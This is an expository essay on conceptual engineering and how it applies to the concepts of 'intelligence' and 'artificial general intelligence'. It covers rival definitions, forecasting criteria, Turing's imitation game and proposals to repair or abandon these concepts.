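# Conceptual engineering applied to "intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence"

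## What conceptual engineering is

Conceptual engineering is the deliberate design, assessment and spread of concepts. A concept here is a way of sorting things. The concept of a planet, for example, sorts bodies in space into planets and non-planets, and all the planets make up the concept's extension. Words express concepts, and one word can express several. Lexicographers and many philosophers study the concepts people already have, while conceptual engineers ask which concepts people ought to have and may then try to get those concepts into use.

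Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, distinguish three things a philosopher might be doing when she argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. She might be describing the concept of war that people already use, making a claim about war itself regardless of what anyone's concept covers, or proposing that people count such attacks as war from now on, whether or not they did before. If she is making a proposal, citing the dictionary does not answer it. A critic would have to show that the new classification works worse than the old one.

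Philosophers practiced conceptual engineering long before it had a name. The usual forerunner is Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which replaces an inexact everyday concept with an exact one. Many writers credit the name to Simon Blackburn in 1999, although David Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, traces it to Richard Creath's work on Carnap in 1990. People outside philosophy also do conceptual engineering. Veit and Browning (2026), in *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*, imagine an engaged couple drawing up a guest list. Brian counts distant relatives who live nearby as family, while Alex leaves out closer relatives because they live across Europe. Analyzing the word "family" won't settle who gets an invitation, so the couple has to ask what the category is for.

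### Three ways to take the question "What is X?"

Much of the current method goes back to *Gender and Race* (2000), by the philosopher Sally Haslanger. Haslanger points out that the question "What is knowledge?" is ambiguous, and separates three kinds of inquiry that would answer it.

A conceptual inquiry asks what people's concept of knowledge is. The inquirer can compare general principles with judgements about particular cases and adjust each to the other until they fit, a procedure philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A descriptive inquiry examines the things people apply the word to and asks what kind, if any, they belong to. The standard examples come from natural science, but the kind may be social. For example, an inquirer could survey everything that has counted as a citizen or a democracy and look for what explains why people are inclined to group those cases together.

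In an ameliorative inquiry, the inquirer first asks why people need a concept and what intellectual or practical task it does or should help them with. Haslanger called this kind of inquiry "analytical" in 2000 and adopted "ameliorative" later. The inquirer then asks whether the concept serves people's legitimate purposes well and, if not, which concept would serve them better. The word "legitimate" makes the inquiry partly ethical, since a concept that serves an unjust purpose efficiently does not pass.

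Haslanger's own case was gender. She wanted a concept that would help people identify and fight injustice, so she defined women by social position, roughly as the group that a society places below men. She accepted that someone could be a woman in this sense without having a female body. She was asking "how we might usefully revise what we mean", not claiming that people had meant this all along. For Haslanger, ordinary usage and empirical findings inform the answer but do not override the purpose, because the inquirer ends by stipulating which phenomenon the term should pick out. She also grants that the three inquiries overlap. Her own proposal depends on the descriptive claim that societies rank people in this way, and would lose much of its point if that claim were false.

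### Repairing concepts and building them

Herman Cappelen, whose book *Fixing Language* (2018) was the starting point for much of the later debate, defines conceptual engineering as "assessing and improving our deficient representational devices". He prefers "representational devices" to "concepts" because philosophers disagree about what concepts are and whether there are any. Cappelen and David Plunkett, in their introduction to *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020), divide the work into assessing these devices, proposing improvements, and trying to put the improvements into practice.

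Chalmers bases a wider definition on how engineers describe their own profession. Most of their definitions come down to designing, building and analysing objects. For concepts, he replaces "building" with "implementing", and "analysing" with "evaluating" because "analysing a concept" already has another meaning in philosophy. Conceptual engineering thus becomes the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. The designer offers a definition, rules of inference or model cases. People implement the concept by using it and trying to get others to use it. The evaluator checks how well the concept plays the roles that people want it to play. In practice the stages overlap, as they do when programmers write, run, test and rewrite software.

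Chalmers objects that Cappelen's definition covers only repair. Nobody would define bridge engineering as the improvement of deficient bridges, because building a new bridge is the standard case. Cappelen had acknowledged that concepts could be built from scratch and said that this was not his project, so the two disagree more about what the term should cover than about the facts. Chalmers concedes this, saying that if philosophers turn out to use "conceptual engineering" only for repair, then he is proposing to re-engineer that concept too. He still thinks the wider use is better because repair and construction have a great deal in common, and he holds that new concepts have been at least as important as repaired ones.

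Chalmers therefore distinguishes re-engineering, which repairs or replaces an existing concept, from new design, which he calls "de novo" engineering. His example of new design is supervenience. One family of properties supervenes on another when any two things alike in the second must also be alike in the first. If beauty supervenes on pigment, for example, two canvases with identical pigment cannot differ in beauty. Philosophers developed this concept during the twentieth century for arguments about whether the mind is physical, and they had no faulty concept of supervenience to repair. The line between the two kinds of engineering is not always sharp. New York built a new Tappan Zee Bridge beside the old one in order to replace it, and Chalmers counts such cases as re-engineering even though the structure was new.

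Veit and Browning argue that Chalmers's definition gives little guidance on how to do conceptual engineering in practice, and that Cappelen's is too broad, since drawings, scientific models and instruments are also representational devices. Their own definition covers concepts, categories and systems of classification, and requires the engineer to determine the contexts and purposes in which people use a concept and should use it, a step the other definitions leave implicit. This step brings Haslanger's question into the definition. It also exposes conflicts, because the same concept may have to serve both science and morality, as in their example of health.

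### Old words and new words

Someone with a new concept still has to choose a word for it. Chalmers calls reusing an old word "homonymous" engineering and using a different word "heteronymous" engineering, or more plainly, "same-word" and "different-word" engineering. Campaigners for same-sex marriage did same-word engineering. They could have settled for "civil union", a new expression with a clear definition, but "marriage" already had a place in law and in people's lives, and couples who gained the word also gained the standing that went with it. The philosopher Ned Block did different-word engineering on "consciousness", which he thought covered several different things. He left the old word's meaning alone and added a prefix, using "access consciousness" for one of them to distinguish it from "phenomenal consciousness".

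Chalmers thinks the choice between redefining an old word and coining a new one matters little in theory, because an ideal reasoner could state every claim in either vocabulary. It matters more in practice because people have strong associations with particular words. An old word brings prestige and an established role, but it causes confusion while several meanings circulate. It also invites the objection P. F. Strawson made to Carnap, that the engineer has changed the subject. An engineer who coins a new word can admit to changing the subject, but then has to persuade people to learn the word. Changing an old word's meaning is harder still if semantic externalism is right, since on that view meaning depends partly on history, experts and the world, outside any speaker's control.

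### Four responses to a faulty concept

Burgess and colleagues list several kinds of defect a concept can have: cognitive defects, which get in the way of good reasoning; moral and political defects; theoretical defects, which hold back a science; and semantic defects, where a word has an incoherent or incomplete meaning, or none at all. Cappelen argues, in his "Master Argument" for the field, that people who speak and theorise should make sure their words have as good meanings as possible, and that the best meanings for the central terms of philosophy will typically differ from their current ones. Cappelen and Plunkett distinguish four responses to a defective concept.

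One option is to leave a concept as it is, even if it is flawed. Matti Eklund and Kevin Scharp have explored the idea that the concept of truth is inconsistent. The evidence is the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Even if the concept is inconsistent, someone who says "That's true" about a weather report doesn't run into this problem and has no reason to speak differently.

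One can improve the concept. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet", adding the requirement that it has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto no longer counted as a planet, but the eight larger planets still did, and astronomers kept the word.

One can replace the concept, for some purposes or everywhere. Scharp proposes replacing truth with two concepts, "ascending truth" and "descending truth", in advanced theoretical work such as the study of logic and language. Ascending truth keeps the rule that allows a step from a statement to the claim that it is true, and descending truth keeps the rule that allows the step back. Neither has both rules, which together produce the contradiction.

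Finally, one can abandon the concept. In *The Concept of Democracy*, Cappelen (2023) argues for dropping the words "democracy" and "democratic" in many or most important contexts, because they are defective and better terms are easily available. He is not attacking any form of government. He thinks people who argue about whether democracy is good would do better to ask more specific questions about how groups make collective decisions. He expects most readers to find this hard to believe.

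The truth example shows that the responses can be combined, since people can keep a concept in conversation and drop it in logic. Chalmers calls the more general lesson from such cases concept pluralism. He thinks relatively few concepts are so bad that everyone should give them up, and an old concept that fails at one job may still be useful for another. Anyone who proposes a new concept should therefore explain why people should not keep both the old one and the new one.

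### "Intelligence" and "AGI"

The word "intelligence" has at least two uses. In ordinary English it is a word of praise, and two speakers can disagree about whether a remark or a plan is intelligent without either of them misusing the word. Psychologists also use it for a trait they measure. An IQ test compares a person's performance on a set of tasks with that of other people of about the same age, with the average score set at 100. A score places a person within a human population, and it is not obvious what it would mean for something outside that population.

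People tend to find a machine's performance less intelligent once they are used to it. *Turing's Conceptual Engineering* (Miłkowski 2022) illustrates this tendency with a quip that Douglas Hofstadter credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". If the standard for intelligence moves whenever a machine meets it, people cannot use it to judge whether a machine is intelligent. Haslanger's three kinds of inquiry would approach this problem differently. A conceptual inquirer would study which performances speakers call intelligent, and a descriptive inquirer would look for one underlying trait behind them. An ameliorative inquirer would ask what researchers, teachers or regulators need the word for.

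"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is a much more recent expression. AI researchers took it up in the 2000s to distinguish the goal of broad, roughly human-level ability from "narrow" AI, systems that do one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. In Chalmers's terms, this began as different-word engineering by means of a modifier, as with Block's "access consciousness". The modifier does not specify how broad a system has to be or which people it has to match, and "intelligence" still has the ambiguities described above. The expression has since gained prestige and users of its own, so anyone who offers a definition of AGI today is doing same-word re-engineering.

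### Turing's replacement question

Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence", is a famous attempt to change how people apply such concepts to machines. It begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing declined to answer by defining "machine" and "think", arguing that definitions that followed normal use would make the answer a matter for an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with one he thought closely related and much less ambiguous, which was whether a machine could do well in an "imitation game" where a judge exchanges typed messages and has to work out whether a machine or a human being is replying.

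Miłkowski reads Turing's imitation game as conceptual engineering. Turing partly replaces the vague concept of thinking with a sharper concept of intelligence, rather than describing the existing concept. The game is what Daniel Dennett calls an intuition pump, a thought experiment designed to draw out a judgement, and Miłkowski examines how it is set up. Typed messages hide the machine's body. The conversation can cover any topic, and the machine is compared with a typical adult, so a program that imitates a paranoid patient proves little. In 1952 Turing added that the jury should not be expert about machines. Descartes had held that no mechanism could use words to declare its thoughts, and Wittgenstein found the sentence "A machine thinks" somehow nonsensical. A reader who can imagine a machine winning the game has already given up both positions, even if no machine ever wins it. Turing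 also hoped that usage would change, and wrote that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of thinking machines "without expecting to be contradicted".

Other readers take the game as an operational definition, one that defines a concept by the procedure for testing whether it applies. On that reading, anything that passes is intelligent. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, finds no textual evidence for this interpretation, and Turing said in a radio discussion that he did not want to give a definition of thinking. Miłkowski analysed about 185,000 words of Turing's writing with software that treats words as similar in meaning when they appear in similar contexts. The software found that the words closest to "definition" were "test" and "example", and he concludes that the game comes very close to an operational definition despite Turing's denial.

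This evidence is weak because the body of text is small, as Miłkowski acknowledges, and two words can appear in similar sentences without having similar meanings. His comparison with Turing's earlier paper on computability is stronger evidence. Turing wanted a definition in that paper, and he gave a formal one and defended it with thought experiments. In 1950 he offered a thought experiment without a formal definition, which fits the view that he was preparing the ground for a theory he did not yet have.

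Miłkowski's paper makes a good case that Turing proposed re-engineering the concept of intelligence, but a weaker case that the concept changed because of him. One referee, whose report accompanies the paper, asked what the notion of intelligence was before Turing, what was wrong with it and how he changed it, and suggested comparing his usage with that of earlier and later writers. The published version analyses only Turing's words.

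If the game is an operational definition, a machine that passes is intelligent and no further question remains. On Miłkowski's reading, a pass would show that a machine can hold an open-ended human conversation, and researchers would still have to work out what intelligence is.

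## What the concept is for and what is wrong with it

Whether a concept is faulty depends on what people need it for. "Tall" is vague, but it is good enough for pointing out a friend in a crowd. It is too vague for a fairground that wants to keep small children off a ride, which has to set a minimum height. The first step in an ameliorative inquiry into "AGI" is therefore to identify what people need the concept for, and the next is to look for faults.

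### Four jobs for one concept

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, separates four functions that a definition of AGI could serve: helping people coordinate, supporting forecasts, triggering precautions, and settling whether a given system is AGI ("adjudication").

Coordination means giving people with different interests a shared vocabulary. Someone who organises a workshop on AGI needs researchers to know roughly whether their work belongs there. A vague definition does little harm as long as everyone has roughly the same idea of what AGI is.

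A definition for forecasting has to support calibrated predictions. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events she gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Checking this requires knowing whether and when each event happened, so the definition should refer to something measurable, preferably with a trend to follow. It does not have to capture anything deep, since a forecaster can sensibly predict when a machine will first score 90% on a particular exam even if nobody would accept that exam as a public standard for general intelligence.

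According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee asks what he will grade this one against. For comparison, Lee cites an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which gave a median date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel was forecasting a system that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times what a person costs. Without Benaich's definition, nobody can tell how much of the 23-year gap between the two dates is a disagreement about the future rather than about what "AGI" means.

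A definition of AGI that triggers precautions has to apply before the precautions are needed. Just as a smoke alarm that burnt toast can set off is better than one that responds only to a large fire, the definition can include some systems that later turn out not to deserve the name, provided that an unnecessary precaution does less harm than a late one.

Adjudication requires a definition that lets independent, competent judges reach the same verdict about a system, even when some of the parties have a lot at stake. False positives matter here because somebody gains or loses by them, and each side will read vague wording in its own favour. Aguilera Briones designs a definition for adjudication because regulations, contracts and investments can all depend on a public yes or no, but accepts that the concept's other functions are legitimate and would need different priorities.

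The concept's jobs can conflict even when everyone agrees on the evidence. Suppose evaluators think there is a one-in-five chance that a new system can do everything a skilled programmer can. An official deciding whether to tighten security around it should probably act as if it can, but a judge deciding whether a company owes a payment that falls due once such a system exists should find that this hasn't been shown. One could keep a single definition and vary the standard of proof, as courts do between civil and criminal cases. But the definition would have to be precise enough for the judge, and officials may want precautions in place before any system has the full ability.

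Aguilera Briones's list is probably incomplete, because AI researchers also use "AGI" to name a goal and companies use it to raise money. Aguilera Briones thinks the term spread as a marketing and fundraising label faster than anyone gave it testable content. A definition loose enough for a company to announce AGI whenever that suits it would serve marketing and fundraising very well. But Haslanger restricts ameliorative inquiry to legitimate purposes, so an ameliorative inquirer should not design a definition for that use.

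### Several definitions and hidden parameters

The most obvious fault is that people use the term "AGI" for several concepts. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, collected definitions of AGI in a 2026 essay, including two from OpenAI. The company describes AGI in one place as systems generally smarter than humans, and in another as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system picks up skills that its training data did not cover. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who wrote some of the early work on AGI, described a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. A system could meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others.

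This fault shows when two people agree about what a system did but give opposite verdicts on it. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. As Aguilera Briones recounts, critics largely accepted the team's description of the model's behaviour but disputed whether that behaviour amounted to general intelligence. One test for this fault is to ask both sides to restate their claims without the word "AGI". If they then have nothing left to argue about, they were using one word for two concepts.

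Toner explains why this mattered less in the past. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, a system would have met most of the definitions at about the same time. But AI's abilities are jagged. A system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find easier, so AI may meet different definitions many years apart. Toner links to people who claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had already arrived, while others put it a decade or more away.

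Two people can also disagree while quoting the same definition. Aguilera Briones finds at least three hidden parameters in "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Changing the reference class alone can reverse the verdict. A system that translates forty languages passably will beat the average adult, who speaks one or two, but will lose to a professional translator in any one of those languages. The translator's score also depends on whether she has a dictionary, a deadline and a reason to try hard.

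Hidden parameters are easier to fix than rival definitions, because someone can write down the missing details. Doing so becomes urgent when the person making the claim also chooses those details. A company that chooses the tasks and the people its system is compared with after seeing the system's results can reach almost any verdict it likes.

### How criteria move a forecast

Two long-running questions on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, show how much the details of a definition of general AI matter. In a copy of the site's question list from October 2026, the community's median date was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general AI" and just over three years later, 8 November 2030, for the first "general AI system".

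Most of the explanation is what a system has to do for each question to resolve. The criteria for the weaker question come from an older copy of it, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The criteria for the stronger question come from a market that copies them, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on questions like these. Both questions require a single unified system to meet all the criteria, so a developer cannot combine four specialised programs.

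| | Weakly general AI | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win silver in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of academic questions |
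| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on interview-level programming problems, counting only one answer to each |
| Learning or physical skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
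| Human standard | A typical college-educated person could easily do all of it | At least some people could do it |
| Median in October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The stronger version has a harder conversation test, and its exams call for specialists. It also compares the system with "at least some" people instead of a typical graduate. No single person has to be able to do everything on the list, and very few could. But the model Ferrari probably accounts for much of the gap, because it is the only criterion in either list that requires a robot. *Forecasting AGI*, a 2025 blog post from Forecasting AI Futures, found that AI was furthest from meeting the robotics and programming criteria. Because programming ability was improving quickly, it predicted that robotics would delay the result, and that a system able to do every purely intellectual task might arrive first.

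The same post has some evidence for this. When the stronger Metaculus question had a median of about mid-2030, a Manifold market gave a 47% chance that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can would arrive before 2028. The comparison is rough, because Manifold has different users and its market's wording left more to the judgement of whoever settles it. Still, the earlier date is what we would expect if the robot requirement were causing much of the delay.

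The weaker forecast also requires that the system has seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. A developer that trains a model on much of the public web would have trouble showing this, so a system could do the mathematics easily and still not count. Both questions resolve only after a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a panel's ruling, so Metaculus users are partly predicting whether anyone will run these particular tests and report the results. This is an acceptable drawback in a forecast that someone can score, but people who quote the date as "when AGI arrives" leave out these conditions.

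In the older copy of the weaker question, Metaculus called the target "artificial general intelligence", while admitting that AGI was difficult to define and that this was arguably a lower bar than another it had used. The question is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020). In Chalmers's terms, this change is different-word engineering. If the old title had stayed, Metaculus would now have an AGI forecast for 2027 and a forecast for 2030 that readers would also take to be about AGI.

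### Values presented as facts

Putting a model car on the list was also a judgement about which abilities matter. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI contains such judgements, and that the people who write the definitions often present these judgements as technical decisions. The argument starts from the idea that intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling an act cruel, for example, both describes and condemns it. Calling behaviour intelligent likewise describes it and rates it as good of its kind, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour deserves a high rating.

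Blili-Hamelin and colleagues examine several choices of this sort. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work, which implies that other work counts for less. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rejects definitions based on economic value alone because people value other things too, but it leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. The omission can't be justified by saying that physical tasks are harder to test, because Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a simple physical test years earlier, in which a machine has to go into an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee.

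This fault appears when someone defends a boundary as neutral or technical although no experiment could show that it is better than its rivals. An experiment can test whether a robot makes coffee, but not whether making coffee should count. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think nobody can avoid putting values in definitions, but they object to leaving those values unstated, because then nobody else gets the chance to disagree.

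In a footnote, they grant one exception, an exclusion that doesn't hide a value. Some people want the definition of AGI to include human-like mental processes, while others want to define it by results. Whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results is an empirical question, which a definition shouldn't settle. That is a good reason to leave processes out, and it doesn't depend on valuing results more than processes.

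A definer might also try to avoid the problem by claiming very little. "Levels of AGI" begins this way, proposing only a common language for comparing systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the paper goes well beyond this when it argues about what people value besides money. This is a fair criticism of that paper, but it doesn't show that nobody could do better. The Metaculus lists come fairly close, since people can bet on one without believing that assembling a model Ferrari is part of the nature of intelligence. Even so, somebody chose that task over bathing a patient or calming a child, presumably because it is easier to judge.

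### Would more evidence end the dispute?

Two ideas from philosophy suggest that people disagree about AGI not only because they know too little about AI systems, so better tests may not settle the matter. The two ideas lead to different expectations.

If intelligence is a thick concept, evidence can settle the descriptive part of a disagreement but not the part about what deserves a high rating. People can still agree, because they often share the relevant values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also count health as a thick concept, and doctors rarely argue about whether a patient with pneumonia is ill. On this view, researchers who agreed on what they valued in a mind could agree about AGI once they had the evidence.

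The philosopher W. B. Gallie was more pessimistic. He called some concepts, mostly from politics, art and morality, essentially contested, meaning that competent people disagree endlessly about how to apply them even when nobody is confused. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie described. It is a word of praise, it has many parts, people revise it as new cases come up, and rival groups know that others use it differently and turn this to their advantage. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared exemplar, an original case they all claim to follow. Aguilera Briones does not decide whether users of "intelligence" have one. The human mind is an obvious candidate, although people who disagree about AGI also disagree about which parts of it a machine would need to copy.

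The disputes so far don't settle whether AGI is an essentially contested concept, a thick one, or simply a word people use in two ways. The argument over "sparks" of AGI could arise in all three cases. Researchers could test this better by adopting one term for systems that beat most workers at paid tasks and another for systems that learn new skills as fast as people do. If the arguments stopped, the problem was mostly ambiguity. If people went on arguing about which of the two was *real* general intelligence, Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts would look much stronger. Forecasters on Metaculus use separate labels without much trouble, but they earn points for being right about stated criteria, whereas a company that announces AGI wants the title and may not accept "weakly general" instead.

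Aguilera Briones relies on a more modest claim, that evidence about capabilities will not end the disagreement on its own. This is convincing for systems that meet some definitions and miss others, as Toner thinks today's do. It may not hold forever, because a system that outperformed every expert at every task and could learn new ones as quickly as any person would satisfy nearly all the definitions. Those who still disagreed would mostly be people who, like Pennachin and Goertzel, require a machine to have its own thoughts and feelings.

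### When the world changes around a concept

Some concepts work well until circumstances change, and Toner thinks this happened to "AGI". She compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but is spread over a wide area up close. While every AI system was narrow, people could use "artificial general intelligence" to mean something very different, and it didn't matter that they pictured slightly different things. In her view, today's best systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others', so the term no longer picks out anything in particular. Calling a system "general, not narrow" now doesn't tell a listener whether it is a chatbot that already exists or a machine that nobody has built.

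Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that philosophers who write about conceptual engineering overlook such cases because they assume the engineer's task is to improve a deficient concept. When a new technology disrupts people's concepts, the engineer is more often trying to keep those concepts working, which Hopster and Löhr call adaptation, as opposed to amelioration.

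Their clearest case is brain death. By the 1960s, mechanical ventilators could keep some patients with severe brain injuries breathing indefinitely although their brains showed no significant activity. Doctors and families did not know whether to regard these patients as alive or dead, whether switching off the ventilator would be killing, or whether surgeons could use the organs for transplants. Doctors resolved the uncertainty by introducing the concept of brain death, along with rules for treating brain-dead patients. The old concept of death had been adequate before ventilators, because nobody had needed to classify a patient who was still breathing but whose brain had stopped working.

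Hopster and Löhr call this kind of disruption a conceptual gap, because people had no concept for the new state and no rules for dealing with it. They also describe conceptual overlaps, where two existing concepts both seem to fit. For example, people can see an AI system as both an agent and an object and not know which rules apply. "AGI" seems to have left a conceptual gap. The concept combined breadth with roughly human-level ability, and for a long time nobody had to choose between them because no machine had either. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, clearly had breadth but was below human level in most ways. People filled the gap with "general-purpose artificial intelligence", a term Toner finds comically close to the old one.

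It is fair to object that adapting a concept is just repairing it, since a concept that no longer does its job is defective now, whatever it was like before. Hopster and Löhr partly accept this. They agree that an adaptation can count as an improvement, but only relative to the changed circumstances, and they apply adaptation to the whole network of concepts. Much of the difference is in emphasis, but one practical consequence is that an adapted concept may need adapting again. A definition of AGI based on what current systems can't do will probably need revising for the same reason.

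"AGI" is not a pure case of adaptation either, because the technology partly exposed an old fault. The early definitions already contained the hidden parameters, but people could ignore them because no machine came near the threshold.

### Is the concept worth repairing?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the concept of general intelligence is not worth repairing. In a post in October 2025 she compared it to phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. Chemists dropped phlogiston, rather than redefining it, once they could explain burning with oxygen. Scientists now break intelligence down into many capabilities that can occur in different combinations, and Vallor thinks this explains whatever "general intelligence" once explained, but better.

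Research on human intelligence gives her some support. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single hidden factor, *g*, to explain this. Psychologists look for such factors by factor analysis, a statistical method that tries to account for many correlated scores with a few underlying variables. Critics cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the method can show that a common cause is possible but cannot rule out other causes that would produce the same scores. But the correlations are real, and a psychologist can use *g* as shorthand for them without claiming that it causes anything. So even for humans, the comparison with phlogiston may go too far.

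Vallor's argument also depends on what someone means by AGI. It is strongest against the view that general intelligence is a single quantity engineers can increase. It doesn't affect definitions that only list what a machine has to accomplish, because a machine could outperform people at most paid work by having many separate abilities.

This is roughly the reply in 4gravitons' blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, which quotes Vallor and sympathises with her. The blogger agrees that general intelligence makes little sense as a scientific goal, partly because no heuristic (a fast but unreliable method of solving problems) works well on every problem. But the blogger thinks AGI makes sense as a product, much as a word processor does. Processing words is not a single scientific ability. Typewriters could do some of it, and people still pay writers to do the rest.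 Yet people have a good idea of what a word processor is, and it changed office work without doing everything a secretary did in the 1960s. AGI would likewise be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

The analogy works well for coordination but less well for adjudication, because very little depends on whether a plain text editor counts as a word processor. If a tax or a contract depended on it, lawyers would soon be arguing about how many features a program needs. "Enough tasks" leaves open the same questions as the definitions it replaces, including whose tasks count, at what price and how well they must be done. It also keeps the value judgement that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found in OpenAI's definition, because it counts only paid work.

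Toner also wants people to move on from "AGI", although she thinks it was once useful. Her suggested replacements depend on what the speaker means. People who expect AI to change the world suddenly should name the milestone that would cause the change, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a human being, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. People who only mean that AI still has a long way to go can say that, or use "superintelligence", which she thinks is still far enough off for a fuzzy word to be useful. One reader replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing. If the reader is right, "superintelligence" will also stop being useful, probably faster than "AGI" did.

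In *On Travelling Concepts*, the philosopher Martin Stokhof (2025) objects to the whole project of replacing concepts with better ones. He argues that a concept can change somewhat as it moves between practices and still be recognisably the same concept. People use "explanation" differently when they ask why a friend is angry, discuss an experiment, or teach calculus. None of these uses is the one real concept of explanation, and it would be strange to call any of them faulty. Stokhof calls this pluralism without relativism, because the world, the human body and the purposes of each practice limit which uses are workable. He also asks what gives a conceptual engineer the authority to say which concept is better, and how she would get anyone to adopt it.

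Applied to AGI, this would mean that a researcher, an investor and a regulator can each use the word in a way that suits their work. Stokhof accepts that people tighten their terms whenever they need to, for example in a contract, and that some uses are simply wrong, but he rejects the idea of one correct version for everybody. The weak point is that "AGI" often appears without its context. A listener can usually tell from the conversation which kind of explanation someone wants, but an investor who reads in a headline that a laboratory has achieved AGI can't tell whether the claim comes from research, a sales pitch or a contract.

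Chalmers's pluralism is similarly tolerant, but while Stokhof has one concept that varies, Chalmers would keep several concepts and give each its own job. This suits the functions that Aguilera Briones distinguishes. Forecasters could use a checklist, safety officials a threshold that errs on the early side, and judges a test that independent people can repeat, while researchers could keep using the loose idea to describe what they are working towards.

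Pluralism of this kind needs different words, or at least clear labels, because when concepts share a name, people use one for purposes meant for another. If safety officials called their early threshold "AGI", many investors would take its first false alarm as official confirmation that AGI had arrived, and the company that triggered it could quote the officials in its advertising.

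## Redesigning "intelligence" for research

The uses of "intelligence" discussed so far are mostly public, such as forecasting AGI or settling whether a company has built it. Psychologists, biologists who study animal behaviour and AI engineers instead use the word to explain what people, animals or machines do, and they could learn more from each other if they used it in the same way. Vallor thinks the concept of general intelligence can't be saved. The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo thinks a better concept of intelligence is possible, though he finds it tempting to drop the word from science altogether because researchers have studied intelligence for at least a century and still struggle to say what it is. His paper *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022), in the journal *Erkenntnis*, is a good example of how to design a better concept.

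### Five requirements

Before proposing a concept, Coelho Mollo sets out what it would have to be like, and why:

- Species-neutrality: the concept must not favour one species in advance. People have often treated things that only humans seem to do, such as playing chess or using language, as the mark of intelligence. A researcher who does this will judge an octopus by how far it falls short of a person, although the human standard has little to do with what an octopus needs.
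- Origin-neutrality: the concept must not favour evolved systems over designed ones. Machines may have kinds of intelligence that no living thing has, and researchers who take living things as the model would overlook them.
- Multiple realisability: the concept must not require a particular mechanism, because very different bodies and internal organisations may produce intelligence. Coelho Mollo would give this up if research showed that only one kind of organisation works, but he doesn't want a definition to decide that beforehand.
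- Epistemic distinctiveness: the concept must help researchers explain something that "cognition" and "rationality" don't already cover. Otherwise it is only another word for one of them.
- Responsiveness to scientific practice: the concept must refine what researchers already mean. It can't simply combine their definitions, because those conflict, but it should start from them.

Most of his proposal follows from this list. The three neutral requirements push him towards a concept that refers only to behaviour, since a criterion about bodies, origins or mechanisms would favour some systems over others. Behaviour is also fairly easy to observe. To respect scientific practice, he then looks for what existing definitions share, and finds that four features keep coming up in different fields. On his account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is often enough

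- general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new, changing or uncertain;
- goal-directed, meaning appropriate to goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, meaning that it changes appropriately in the light of the system's past dealings with the world.

Coelho Mollo uses the requirement of distinctiveness to decide how demanding the concept of intelligence should be. Generality and flexibility come in degrees, but he prefers a threshold to saying that everything from bacteria upwards has a little intelligence. "Cognition", as he uses the word, already covers perception, habits and simple kinds of learning, so calling a bacterium slightly intelligent adds almost nothing to calling it cognitive. He leaves the threshold vague and would put it wherever it helps researchers most. Bacteria and plants could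 still pass it if someone showed that their behaviour is general and flexible often enough. He suggests that the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo were rational within their games, since they chose winning moves, but not intelligent, since they could do nothing else.

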